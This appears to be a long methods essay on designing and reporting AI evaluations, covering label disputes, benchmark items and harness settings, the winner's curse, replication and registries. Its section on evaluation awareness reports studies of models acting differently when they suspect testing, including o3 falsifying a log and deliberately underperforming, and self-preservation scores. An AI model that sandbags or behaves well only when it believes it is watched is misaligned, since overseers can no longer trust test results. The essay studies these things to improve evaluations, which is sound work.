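*DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, shows how much a measured harm rate can depend on the handling of disputed labels. Two annotators labelled each of 525 responses and agreed on 382, of which 17.5% were harmful. A further rater judged 57 of the other 143 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. Counting all the disputed responses as safe would have given a rate of about 13%, and counting them all as harmful would have given 40%. Leaving them out removed the responses most likely to be subtly harmful.

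Raters will disagree most in the groups that matter most to a comparison of rubrics, because rubrics tend to differ on borderline cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rated prompts that a strong automatic classifier had misclassified, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). In the audit for *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two raters discussed every disagreement but still judged only 132 of the 240 responses clearly safe or clearly harmful.

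When experts disagree about transcripts, the developer can check whether its conclusions hold however the disagreements are settled. For example, two experts might disagree about 14 of the 70 sampled transcripts that only B flagged. Counting all 14 as acceptable would leave 35 real failures, or 70 when scaled up to all the transcripts that only B flagged. Even if all 20 of the transcripts that only A flagged were real failures, B would still catch 50 more than A, so the disputes don't affect the finding that B catches more.

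The estimate of the overall rate is more sensitive to individual labels. Each unflagged transcript that the experts read represents 13, so changing one label moves the estimate by 0.65 percentage points. If experts mislabel one in 100 acceptable outputs as a failure, they should expect to label about one of the 120 a failure even if all are acceptable. At least two more experts should therefore read any unflagged transcript labeled a failure before the developer counts it as 13 failures.

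*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, has a good procedure for collecting such labels. Two experts reviewed each output without seeing the model's name, the automatic scores or each other's verdicts. The researchers calculated agreement from these first labels before a third expert settled the doubtful cases.

Evaluators should keep each person's labels as well as the combined ones. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, for labels on descriptions of computer code, combining people's labels often makes a language-model judge appear to match or surpass people. The combined label is less noisy than any one person's, so a judge may agree with it more closely than two people agree with each other. A fair comparison would test a single person against the combined label of the others.

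Better instructions can reduce some disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three language models, all using the same detailed definitions of harm. The models were unanimous more often than the people, though that doesn't show they were right. The human majority and the model majority disagreed in 91 cases. One recurring cause was that people put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, instead of checking whether it met the definition they were given. Training can correct that kind of mistake.

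Other disagreements are about what a good response is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who assessed AI responses about mental health differed because they held different clinical philosophies, and it argues that averaging their scores can't resolve this. For example, one clinician might want a chatbot to direct every distressed user to a crisis line, while another thinks it should first keep the person talking. A developer whose experts split this way has to either decide which behaviour it wants before comparing how well rubrics measure failures, or calculate the results separately under each view. If one rubric catches more failures under both views, the developer can choose it for finding failures without settling the disagreement.

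## Testing how benchmark items and settings are chosen

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark authors choose test items and the settings models run under. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model screened out irrelevant papers, and 29 specialists read the remaining 522 and kept 445. One reviewer coded each paper, and a random 46 papers got a second review. Agreement between reviewers was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52), so the review's percentages are approximate.

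Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% reported any uncertainty estimate or statistical test. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from whatever datasets were easily available. Some of the items did in another 27.0%, though the paper reporting these figures elsewhere gives 27.0% as the share for both groups combined. Only 17.1% used any random sampling.

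About 8.1% of the benchmarks in the review (roughly 36) were about alignment, and the search missed tests that companies publish without peer review. The review is therefore mainly evidence about academic tests of capability.

### What the eight recommendations rest on

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations based on expert judgment, some of which also draw on earlier experiments or statistical theory. The first author drafted them after reading 50 of the papers and all the reviewers' notes, and several authors revised them over five meetings.

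| Recommendation | Main support |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Expert judgment |
| Measure only that | Findings that strict answer formats and complex instructions can lower scores for unrelated reasons |
| Choose items that represent the whole task | Sampling theory, and findings that small changes of wording affect models |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused datasets | Expert judgment |
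| Prepare for contamination (test items that leak into training data) | Finding that models did worse on new questions resembling those in a popular maths benchmark |
| Use statistics to compare models | Statistical theory |
| Analyse the errors | Expert judgment, with examples |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Expert judgment, based on ideas from psychological testing |

The earlier experiments show that the problems are real, but the review did not test whether following the advice makes a benchmark measure better. Some of the advice hardly needs testing, since writing down a definition takes almost no time. But writing new items instead of reusing old ones can take weeks, so it would be useful to know how much it helps.

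### Comparing two ways of writing items

Suppose a developer needs 400 new scenarios to test whether its agents falsely claim to have finished a task. Its writers usually invent scenarios from a definition of the behaviour. A colleague proposes adapting a random sample of real requests instead.

The team could list 400 topics, such as fixing a failing test or summarising a contract, and randomly assign 200 to each writing procedure. Otherwise, one set of writers might pick easier topics. The team should also randomly assign each writer to one procedure. It then runs every model on all 400 resulting scenarios and computes the official score from the 200 written in the usual way.

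The outcome is how well each half predicts something outside the test, such as the rate of false claims that experts find in a random sample of real sessions. Real requests have an obvious advantage by this measure, but invented scenarios may be better for finding rare failures.

The number of models limits this experiment more than the number of scenarios does. If one half's rates correlate at 0.6 with the real rates across 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, and writing thousands more scenarios would hardly narrow it. Few developers have real rates for even 12 models. They can get more comparisons by testing several behaviours in each model, or by checking whether each half predicts which behaviours became more common from one release to the next.

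### Items that favour one family of models

Even carefully written items can suit some models better than others. In educational testing, an item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A maths question about cricket scores might be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at maths.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for this effect in five model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They used the answers of thousands of models to five capability benchmarks. In their statistical model, p is the probability that a given model answers an item correctly:

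log(p / (1 − p)) = ability + easiness of the item + family effect.

The ability term can differ between kinds of item, so a model family that is good at law questions in general isn't counted as favoured by each law question. If an item's family effect is +0.5 for one family and −0.5 for another, a 50% chance of answering correctly rises to 62% for a model in the first family and falls to 38% for a model in the second.

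Zheng and Yang split the models in half, so that no organisation or person had models in both groups. They used one group to find the items with the smallest differences between model families, keeping half of each benchmark's items and preserving its mix of subjects and difficulty. They scored the other group on those items alone, then swapped the groups and repeated the process. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and mix. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other.

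| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Changed order on the selected items | Changed order on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings barely changed, and at most 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But a lead of less than one point often depended on which items the benchmark included. Family differences explain only part of this, because in the first four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often on the selected items than on random ones. No family gained consistently, and an audit of the items' content found no explanation. Zheng and Yang don't claim that the selected items make a better test, so this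 is a sensitivity study.

The method is poorly suited to alignment tests because it needs far more models than a developer usually has, and because a difference between model families may be what the test is meant to detect. For example, if one company's models refuse requests about weapons more reliably than their general caution would predict, removing the weapons items would hide a real difference in safety.

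A simpler experiment would suit evaluations in which a language model writes the items. The developer could randomly assign topics to writer models from two companies, then check whether either writer's items make models from its own family look safer.

### Settings that change the answer

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how much the harness affects scores on multiple-choice questions. Twelve open-weight models from four families answered the same 3,679 questions from four benchmarks under 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combined four ways of presenting the question with six orders of the options, and software read the model's written answer. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing and the software takes as its answer the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text.

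Each model's scores under its best and worst configurations differed by 18.5 to 58 percentage points. The top model under the standard configuration, gemma4-31b, scored 88.0% with that configuration and 30.6% with its worst. Of the items a model answered correctly under the standard configuration, it got an average of 85% wrong under at least one other.

Likelihood scoring made the most difference. The models averaged 75% accuracy under the standard configuration. The average fell to 60% when an answer counted only if it was right in all six option orders, to 40% when it had to be right in all four presentations, and to 31% when it had to be right under both likelihood methods as well as the standard one.

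Which model came first also varied across configurations. Gemma4-31b came first in 16 configurations and qwen3-14b in eight, including all six that labelled the options with digits instead of letters. Two other models each came first once, one by a single question and the other by three.

The results give reason to doubt some of the 26 configurations, which Parupudi describes as equally defensible. The lowest score was 28.4%, for gemma4-12b under likelihood scoring, when guessing would give 25%. The same model got 80% right when it wrote out its answers. It could not have done that by luck on thousands of questions, so the lower score is poor evidence of what the model knows. The study also didn't separate wrong answers from answers that the software couldn't read, so some of the differences between configurations may be due to software failures.

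Evaluators sometimes shorten a benchmark to the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. When the settings changed, answers to the 100 best such questions switched between right and wrong for 96% of models, compared with 85% across all questions. Results from a shortened benchmark may therefore depend more on its settings than results from the full one.

These results come from multiple-choice tests, while most alignment evaluations use conversations or agents. The effect sizes therefore don't apply to those evaluations, but the same kind of experiment can be run on them. One of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether models answer truthfully. Its standard configuration put the correct answer first in all 679 questions, a default that can easily go unnoticed.

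A developer could test whether agents in an alignment evaluation should have 20 or 60 steps to complete a task. Suppose it runs 1,000 items under both settings, and 80 produce a failure with 20 steps, 120 with 60 steps, and 60 with both. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2.3 to 5.7. Repeat runs would show how many of the 80 items with different results under the two settings changed by chance, and reading their transcripts may show why the rates differ. For example, agents limited to 20 steps may have run out before they had a chance to misbehave.

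Evaluators who want to estimate behaviour in use can copy their settings from the product itself, whereas most other choices have no such reference. If customers' agents get 60 steps, the test should allow 60, regardless of which step limit gives the higher rate of the behaviour being tested.

### Why the winner's score is too good

A developer that tries several models or settings and reports the best score will usually overstate performance. Every score is partly due to luck, and the best one probably benefited from more luck than the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

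When failures are rare, the lowest measured failure rate among several models can be far below that model's true rate. Suppose ten models each misbehave on 2% of possible items and are tested on 500 items. If their sampling errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 1.1% on average, making that model look almost twice as safe as it is.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias on 14 leaderboards covering programming, customer service and other skills. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. Smaller samples give noisier scores, so they scaled the average excess down to match the full benchmark.

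The estimated bias in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it was 0.9 points for the two systems tied at 79.2%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations with known true scores, it cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error for a single winner fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The method is better at removing the average bias than at estimating the true score of any one model. It also does not account for variation from rerunning the model or the judge.

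The data come from capability tests, but the same arithmetic applies to any ranking of noisy scores, including a ranking of evaluation methods. For example, Bloom compared eleven candidate judges, and the best one's correlation of 0.86 is probably a little too high. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of items and report its score on another.

### Cues that reveal a test

Items can also contain cues that tell a model it is being tested, such as an exam-style question or an implausible task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in scenarios about misbehaving agents depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Rewriting system prompts to look more like those of a deployed product can help a little. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), this made at least 19 of 35 models worse at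 telling tests from real use, but the largest drop in score was about 0.10 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Adding a cue that a prompt is a test can change a model's behaviour considerably. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, began each prompt with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. In almost all the models studied, the note reduced the bias and made the written reasoning mention testing more often.

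Other researchers have suppressed a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity, with mixed results. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for some of them the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model left its self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while inducing awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%.

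### Why a change in behaviour is hard to interpret

An experiment that removes cues from benchmark items can't show by itself which version is closer to real use. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of items that contain cues and on 6% after evaluators remove them. If the model misbehaves in 3% of comparable real sessions, the original items gave the closer estimate, even though they contained cues.

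An intervention on a model's awareness of being tested may also affect its behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified neurons whose activity changed when a model's reasoning mentioned being tested. They then held those neurons at the average level they had in the rest of the reasoning. Holding 5,000 neurons this way reduced the share of responses that mentioned testing to at most 1.4%, from between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark.

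One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, even on questions where its reasoning never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

To find out why, they repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that contributes directly to refusing. This restored about half of the lost refusals (48–57%). The loss of the model's words about testing explained 4–10% of the fall, and the remaining 39–47% could come from weaker unspoken awareness or from other internal changes. An evaluator who treated the whole fall as evidence of hidden danger would therefore have overstated that danger, because the intervention directly suppressed many of the refusals. These figures come from one model, but the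 small role of the words fits an earlier finding, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), that adding or removing such words has at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

An explicit note is also ambiguous because a model may respond to it by trying to please the tester. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic appeared better at detecting signs of evaluation. What the model thinks the test is for matters too. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. Two edits that reduce awareness equally could therefore change behaviour in opposite directions.

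*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that if a task itself makes a model suspect it is being tested, the same task would probably do so in deployment. Removing such tasks would make the evaluation less realistic.

### Measuring awareness as well as behaviour

Evaluators can't rely on what a model writes about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured awareness in six open-weight models in two ways. A probe, a simple classifier of internal activity, could tell test prompts from real ones in every model. A judge found no signs of awareness in the text of at least 93.9% of each model's responses. Across individual prompts, the two measures were only weakly correlated (below 0.19).

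The probe may not be the better measure. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated the format of a prompt from its purpose and found that such probes mostly detect the structured format typical of benchmarks.

A model can also keep acting on its awareness of being tested after it stops mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the difference was 65.3 points.

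OpenAI found a similar ambiguity in o3, an older reasoning model. In a test that gives agents a motive to falsify a log, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about how someone might monitor or grade it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. More reasoning about monitoring or grading doesn't always go with better behaviour. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the share of runs with such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

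### An embedded experiment on realism

A developer with 300 scenarios could list four cues that might reveal that a scenario is a test, such as a fictional company name or a warning about monitoring. It would then run every scenario with several combinations of cues, choosing at random whether to keep or remove each cue. This factorial design shows which cues affect the results.

Where the developer keeps a cue, it should make an equally large edit elsewhere, so that the effect of editing isn't mistaken for the effect of the cue. Each edit should also change only one idea. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) has a good example with two notes, one about the service logging responses to improve quality and the other about a safety team reviewing the logs. Comparing them separates the effect of a safety review from that of logging.

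The developer would record any mention of testing and ask fresh copies of the model to sort the transcripts into tests and real sessions. A third measure comes from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which built tests by continuing real sessions. A judge compared each test with a real transcript and chose the more realistic one. A third of the real transcripts contained misbehaviour, so the judge couldn't use misbehaviour as a sign of a test. The judge also rated the original sessions, to check whether the continuations had made them less realistic.

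A separate judge would score the behaviour without being told which cues the run contained. The judge's prompt must stay fixed because of the effect of rewording that Zhang found.

The developer would then compare each version's failure rate with the rate for similar tasks in real use. Before release, it could use the rate from a deployment simulation instead. It should choose the version whose rate is closest. Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's data, but they may have their own. For its case study, the UK institute used its staff's sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, as examples of real deployment.

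## Reporting, replicating and deciding when a question is settled

With 60 testers, an experiment on definitions of harm would give an interval extending nearly 6 percentage points either side of the estimate. Other teams would have to repeat the experiment to settle the question, and they can repeat it only if the first team reports exactly what it planned and did.

### What to fix before the results come in

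The written plan needs a main outcome, an analysis and the smallest difference that would change practice. Teams often leave out the last. A developer might decide to stop giving testers the definition only if the definition lowers the share of confirmed failures by at least 3 points. An interval from −9 to −4 points would then justify dropping the definition. An interval from −2 to 2 would justify ending the study of the question, because any effect is too small to matter. An interval from −8 to 2 would leave the question open. Without the 3-point threshold, a team could report both of the last two results as "no significant difference".

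The analysis plan should settle decisions that someone might later be tempted to adjust to suit the results, such as when two failures count as one and how to handle a tester who quits halfway. It should also name the exact version of the model, since a single study is by default evidence about one configuration. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends holding that version fixed and stating which people, tasks and AI systems the finding should apply to.

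### What to report

Clinical researchers found that SWAT papers were often the first thing they abandoned when short of time. Arundel, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Trial Forge Guidance 4*, tried to make these papers quicker to write. They first planned a 1,000-word limit but dropped it because complex designs need more room, and supplied model sentences with blanks to fill in. Their guideline has 40 components, of which 35 match items in CONSORT, the usual checklist for reporting randomized trials. Most of the components carry over to AI evaluation with small changes.

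| Items in the SWAT guideline | What to report for an embedded experiment |
|---|---|
| Title, summary, keywords (1a–c) | The term "embedded experiment", the registration number, the host evaluation and the step tested |
| Background and question (2a–b) | Earlier tests of the same comparison, and the question in one sentence |
| Design and later changes (3a–b) | Parallel, crossed or factorial design; allocation ratio; the host's purpose, target models and official method; changes, with reasons |
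| Participants and setting (4a–b) | Who could take part and where they worked, or the source of the transcripts |
| Interventions (5) | Full text of both briefs or rubrics, and all harness settings |
| Outcomes and later changes (6a–b) | The main outcome, who or what judged it, and the judge's exact version and prompt |
| Sample size and stopping (7a–b) | Whether the host fixed the numbers, and any rule for stopping early |
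| Randomization (8a–10) | The method, any blocking, who could see the sequence and who assigned the testers |
| Blinding (11a–b) | Who knew which method was in use, and whether reviewers could guess it |
| Analysis (12a–b) | The planned analysis, including the allowance for clustering by tester |
| Flow, dates and numbers (13a–14b, 16) | Testers assigned, briefed and analysed in each group; dates; every model update |
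| Starting characteristics (15) | Experience and warm-up scores in each group |
| Results (17a–b, 18) | Raw counts, the difference in points and as a ratio, an updated pooled estimate, and unplanned analyses labelled as such |
| Costs (17c) | The cost of using the method and the cost of testing it |
| Harms (19) | Distress to testers, and failures the host missed because of the experiment |
| Discussion (20–23) | Limitations, the models and testers the result should apply to, and whether another test is worthwhile |
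| Registration, protocol, funding, data (24–26 and data sharing) | Links for both the host and the experiment, the funder's role, and raw outputs |

Some of these reports can be very short. In their paper on the infographic, Arundel and colleagues reported in one sentence that there were no changes to the outcomes.

Reports of AI evaluations need to include dates and settings, because a later team can't repeat a comparison without them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on.

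Publishing both briefs in full may be unwise if one contains attacks that still work. A developer could publish that brief without the attacks and give the complete text to a government institute or a trusted outside evaluator, which could pass it to teams that want to repeat the study.

### Advice about disclosure, and tests of practice

Good reporting doesn't show which method works, and most current advice on AI evaluation has not come from testing methods. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 studies that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, and extracted 730 recommendations and observations. Of these items, 44% addressed reporting and transparency, 21% reliability and validity, and 12% reproducibility and operations. Transparency or accountability was an aim of 78% of the items. They conclude that the field sees its weaknesses as "failures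 of disclosure rather than of practice".

The counts support the slightly weaker conclusion that there is plenty of advice about practice but little sign that anyone has tested it. The review deliberately included proposals for reporting standards, which raises the share of items about reporting. When the reviewers instead gave each item a single type, design guidance (22%) was more common than reporting guidance (15%). The 52 sources were mostly recommendations, frameworks and position papers, so the reviewers did not use the standard tools for judging bias in empirical studies.

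Reuel and colleagues also built a public database of evaluation results, which shows how rarely anyone repeats an evaluation. Of its 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold in 94 of them. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of those differences may be due to chance. The database had no link to a preregistered plan for any of its 635 benchmarks, though its sources may not collect such links.

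### Two studies of telephone reminders

Telephone reminders are one of the few recruitment strategies that work, and the evidence on them shows how repeating a study changes what a team can decide. *Trial Forge Guidance 2* (Treweek, Bevan and colleagues, 2020) gives the results of the only two SWATs of these reminders.

| Study | People | Joined with a call | Joined without | Difference (95% interval) |
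|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, return to work | 498 | 31 of 256 | 11 of 242 | 8% (3% to 12%) |
| Canada, bowel cancer screening | 952 | 59 of 480 | 35 of 472 | 5% (1% to 9%) |
| Pooled | 1,450 | 90 of 736 | 46 of 714 | 6% (3% to 9%) |

A pooled estimate is a weighted average in which each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The standard errors here are about 2.4 and 1.9 points, so the Norwegian study gets 38% of the weight and the Canadian one 62%:

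0.38 × 7.6 + 0.62 × 4.9 ≈ 5.9 points.

Whether a question is settled can depend on how large a gain a trial team needs. The Norwegian study alone left a gain of 10 points possible, but the pooled interval stops at 9, so a team that needs 10 can look elsewhere. A team that would be happy with any gain can start telephoning. A team that needs 5 points still doesn't know whether telephoning is enough, because 5 is inside the interval. Treweek and colleagues therefore display the evidence against thresholds of 0, 5, 10 and 15 points and let each team choose its own.

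The pooled result also depends on who was in the studies. Without a call, only 4.5% of people joined in Norway and 7.4% in Canada. Treweek, Bruhn and Gardner (2021), in *Telephone reminders to non-respondents (ID REC4)*, illustrate the benefit with a trial that recruits 30% of the people it approaches. They add 6 percentage points and get 36%. Parker and colleagues multiply by the pooled ratio of 1.94 and get 58%. Both calculations use data from the same 1,450 people, and we can't tell from either study which estimate is closer for such a trial. This is a good reason to report both differences and ratios, and to repeat the test where the starting rate is higher. Parker and colleagues found no third study from the ten years after the Canadian one.

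### Deciding whether another study is needed

Treweek and colleagues propose five criteria for deciding whether to run a SWAT again, and the case for another study is stronger the more of them are met. The criteria can also be applied to definitions of harm in red-teaming briefs. The main evidence on these definitions is a simulation in which attacks succeeded less often when the brief defined harm.

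1. **Is the certainty of the evidence less than high?** Yes. The simulation couldn't separate the effect of definitions from other differences between the briefs.

2. **Is the pooled estimate still moving?** There is nothing to pool from live exercises, so no estimate can have settled.

3. **Does the new setting differ in ways that matter?** Treweek and colleagues compare the population, intervention, comparator, outcome and time. Here the population changes from a model to hired people, and the outcome from one judge's score to failures that reviewers confirm.

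4. **Is the balance of benefit and harm to participants unclear?** Yes. A definition might spare testers some confusion, or make them dwell on disturbing material.

5. **Is the balance for the host unclear?** Adding a definition costs almost nothing, but it could make testers miss failures.

A live study is worthwhile by all five criteria. That result is not very informative, though, because the criteria almost never lead to a decision to stop. Treweek and colleagues wanted to include an example in which the evidence was already sufficient, but couldn't find one.

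### What less uncertainty would be worth

Gkekas, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, added a sixth criterion, which estimates how much a team loses by not knowing the true effect. Their method draws thousands of plausible ratios from the interval for a strategy, along with plausible starting rates. For each pair, the gain per 1,000 people is

gain = 1,000 × starting rate × (ratio − 1).

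The average gain is what a team can expect if it adopts the strategy now. If the average is negative, the team would do better not to adopt it. With perfect knowledge, it would adopt the strategy only when the gain was positive, so the value of removing the uncertainty is

average of max(gain, 0) − max(average gain, 0).

The same calculation works for definitions of harm, with attempts in place of people and confirmed failures in place of joining. Suppose that in an exercise with 60 testers, attempts succeed 15% of the time under the usual brief and nine tenths as often under a brief with a definition. Under the earlier assumptions about clustering, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.62 to 1.31. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, testers given the definition find about five fewer failures per 1,000 attempts on average, so the developer should leave it out. That decision could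 be wrong, and knowing the true ratio would let the developer find about ten more failures per 1,000 attempts on average. If six exercises gave the same ratio, the interval would shrink to 0.77–1.05 and the expected gain from knowing the true ratio would fall to 0.7 failures per 1,000 attempts.

A developer whose testers make 1,200 attempts a year could therefore find up to 12 more failures a year by resolving the uncertainty that remains after one exercise. After six exercises, it could find less than one more a year, so it should study something else. Both figures are upper limits because another study would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

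Gkekas and colleagues recommend more research on a strategy when this value is above the median for strategies of the same kind, which is 4.71 per 1,000 for recruitment. They don't intend the median as a definitive threshold, and it is an awkward cutoff because half of the strategies will fall above it however much is known about them. Evaluators also have no such set of strategies to compare. A developer can instead compare the value with the cost of finding the same number of failures by hiring more testers.

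By the five older criteria, telephone reminders need more study, but the new method puts the value of further research at zero. As Gkekas and colleagues acknowledge, it will do this for any strategy whose interval lies entirely on the side of benefit, however few people took part. The method also assumes starting rates of 10% to 50%, although both studies had rates below 10%. It predicts about 342 extra recruits per 1,000 people, compared with 58 in the studies. With the highest starting rate and the highest ratio in the interval, the formula gives 151 recruits for every 100 people. The older criteria give the better answer here, because the main uncertainty is whether reminders increase recruitment by the same ratio in trials that already recruit well, which the new method assumes.

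The method works only for yes-or-no outcomes in which more (or less) is always better. It can help a developer that wants to find failures, but it can't show whether a rubric gives an accurate failure rate. It also counts a trivial failure the same as a catastrophic one.

### Models that change within months

Six exercises could take several years, and by then the models used in the early ones will no longer be available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that nobody can now rerun, because the provider withdrew four of the study's eight model variants a month after the measurements. Ten of the fifteen models the researchers had originally named were also unavailable.

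Methods can also lose their value as models improve. *What Survives the Next Model?* (Mozumder, 2026) examined 35 papers that built elaborate tools around language models for software engineering. In 37% to 63% of the papers, a newer model with a single automatically generated prompt did better than the tool from a year earlier. These tools performed tasks rather than evaluating models, so the rate may not apply to evaluation methods. The tools that the newer model didn't beat tended to give the model additional insight into the problem. By analogy, a long prompt that makes up for a judge's poor reasoning may soon be useless, while a log of which files an agent deleted should still help better judges.

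Evaluators can respond by testing a method on several generations of models at once. If worked examples help against a company's last four models, they will more plausibly help against its next one. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), which compares older and newer models on coding tasks, shows some of the practical problems. The researchers found it hard to decide which models counted as true successors, and one older model needed special formatting that its newer counterpart did not, so the comparison mixed age with format. When human testers can make only a fixed number of attempts, spreading them over four models also leaves fewer for each.

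Testing several models also shows how much a method's effect varies between them. Imagine that a new brief raises the success rate by 6 points on average across five models, that the effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that each effect is measured almost exactly. The 95% interval for the average runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points, so the brief clearly helps on average. The range for the next model is much wider:

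6 ± 2.78 × 3 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ −3 to 15 points.

With 20 models it would still run from about −0.4 to 12. A report that gives only the average would make the finding look far safer to reuse than it is. Even the wider range holds only if the next model resembles the earlier ones, which a sceptic would doubt after companies change how they train models.

Another answer is to test again on a schedule, such as at every major release. This is easy for rubrics, because a new judge can score a stored set of transcripts that experts have already labelled. The transcripts stay useful after the model that produced them is no longer available, and *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* sensibly advises treating raw outputs as the main product of a study and dating every measurement. But old transcripts may not contain the mistakes that new models make. Repeat tests with people are also too small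 to detect much change. If one exercise with 60 testers can detect an effect as small as 8 points, comparing two such exercises can detect a change in the effect only if it is about 11 points or more.

Evaluators could also favour questions about people, who change more slowly than models. For example, a finding on whether graders become more lenient when they know which company made a model could hold for years. But findings about people also go out of date. Treweek and colleagues note that neither study of telephone reminders explicitly covered mobile phones, which have replaced home phones for many people. Testers adapt to the models they attack, and many evaluations no longer use human testers.

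These replies only partly answer the objection. It remains strong for results about the fine details of prompts for automated attackers and judges, which a developer should treat as advice for the current evaluation and perhaps the next. It is much weaker for findings about blinding, human grading or the choice of items, because there is less reason to expect a new model to reverse them. Further research is also less valuable when its result will soon be out of date, since the developer can use it in fewer evaluations.

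### Who could run a registry

A protocol can be useful even if the study it was written for never runs. *The effectiveness of digital multimedia presentation of trial information on recruitment* describes a SWAT that never began, because new evidence led its host trial to stop before recruiting anyone. The researchers published the protocol anyway so that another trial could use it. A developer that cancels a release could likewise publish the protocol for an experiment it had planned, for use with another model.

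Queen's University Belfast runs a repository of SWAT outlines. Treweek and colleagues explain that it helps researchers avoid duplicating each other's work and gives them ideas for their own trials. According to a directory entry titled *studies within trial or review*, researchers submit a form, staff review it, and those who use a design can log their study in advance and deposit the findings for pooling. The university has a similar repository for experiments on systematic review methods, and *The SWARs Living Map* (Queen's University Belfast, 2025) charts those studies.

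A registry alone may not produce many replications. Clinical research also has funders in the UK, Ireland and Canada that pay for SWATs, and a single British programme, PROMETHEUS, coordinated 42 of them in 31 trials. AI evaluation would probably need the same division of work between a registry, funders and coordinators. A university or non-profit group could keep the registry, since it has no model to defend. One candidate is the coalition behind *Evaluation Cards*, which already collects results from 30 organisations and is in contact with the US and UK government institutes that test AI models. Those institutes could coordinate the experiments, because they may have access to several developers' models before release.

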